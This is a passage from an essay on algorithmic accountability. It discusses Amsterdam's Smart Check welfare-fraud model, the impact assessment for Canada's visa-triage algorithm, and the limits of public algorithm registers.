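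Amsterdam's experience also suggests that regulators would need to ask for profiles repeatedly. The corrected model looked fair in the city's tests, so a profile published then would not have triggered any response. Regulators would also have to specify which measures and groups to report, or organisations could choose the ones that make them look best. A lender could make group B's figures in the table above match group A's by refusing another 200 people in group B, 100 of whom would have repaid, without helping anyone in group A. Cofone and Strandburg would at least require the lender to justify such a one-sided pattern.

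### Who can use what is published

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that making a system visible does not hold anyone to account unless people can understand what they see and have the power to act on it. England's students had help with both. They received their results on the same morning and could compare them, statisticians could read the method, and ministers had to answer to the students' parents.

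Welfare applicants get their decisions one by one and have much less influence. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the pilot.

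Published documents can also contain information that affected people are not looking for. Canada's immigration department has published an impact assessment and a peer review of the algorithm it uses to sort temporary visa applications by risk. The assessment is mostly a multiple-choice questionnaire, with questions such as whether the system uses sensitive data and whether a human is involved. The answers add up to an impact level from I to IV.

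*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents stressed transparency and safeguards, but applicants could not tell how officials had judged them, so they compared cases and guessed. Although the documents described one procedure for everyone, applicants' experiences varied with their position in the world's unequal system of travel rights. Long waits were themselves a serious burden, which the assessment did not adequately cover.

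People who post on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and their guesses about the algorithm may be wrong. But the mismatch is plausible, because someone who has waited for months wants to know why, and learning the system's impact level does not help. Most of these applicants also live abroad and cannot vote in Canada, so they have little leverage even if they find a fault.

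### Algorithm registers

Several governments now keep public registers of the algorithms they use, but there is little evidence that these have led anyone to correct a rule. People can learn from a register that an algorithm exists, and a good entry can help a journalist or lawyer decide which documents to request. Das and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that registers often emphasise complete, standardised entries over context, and can create an appearance of accountability while leaving people unable to understand or contest decisions.

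Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, usefully lists the kinds of data the model used and the three employees who would handle a flagged application. It marks the model as out of use since September 2023, but the text, last changed in September 2025, still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. The entry omits the pilot's results and the reason the city stopped.

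A reader who relied on the entry could conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective system for no reason. The register could prevent this by requiring error rates for each group and an update after every pilot. The city would then have had to add that its corrected model wrongly flagged women more often than men.
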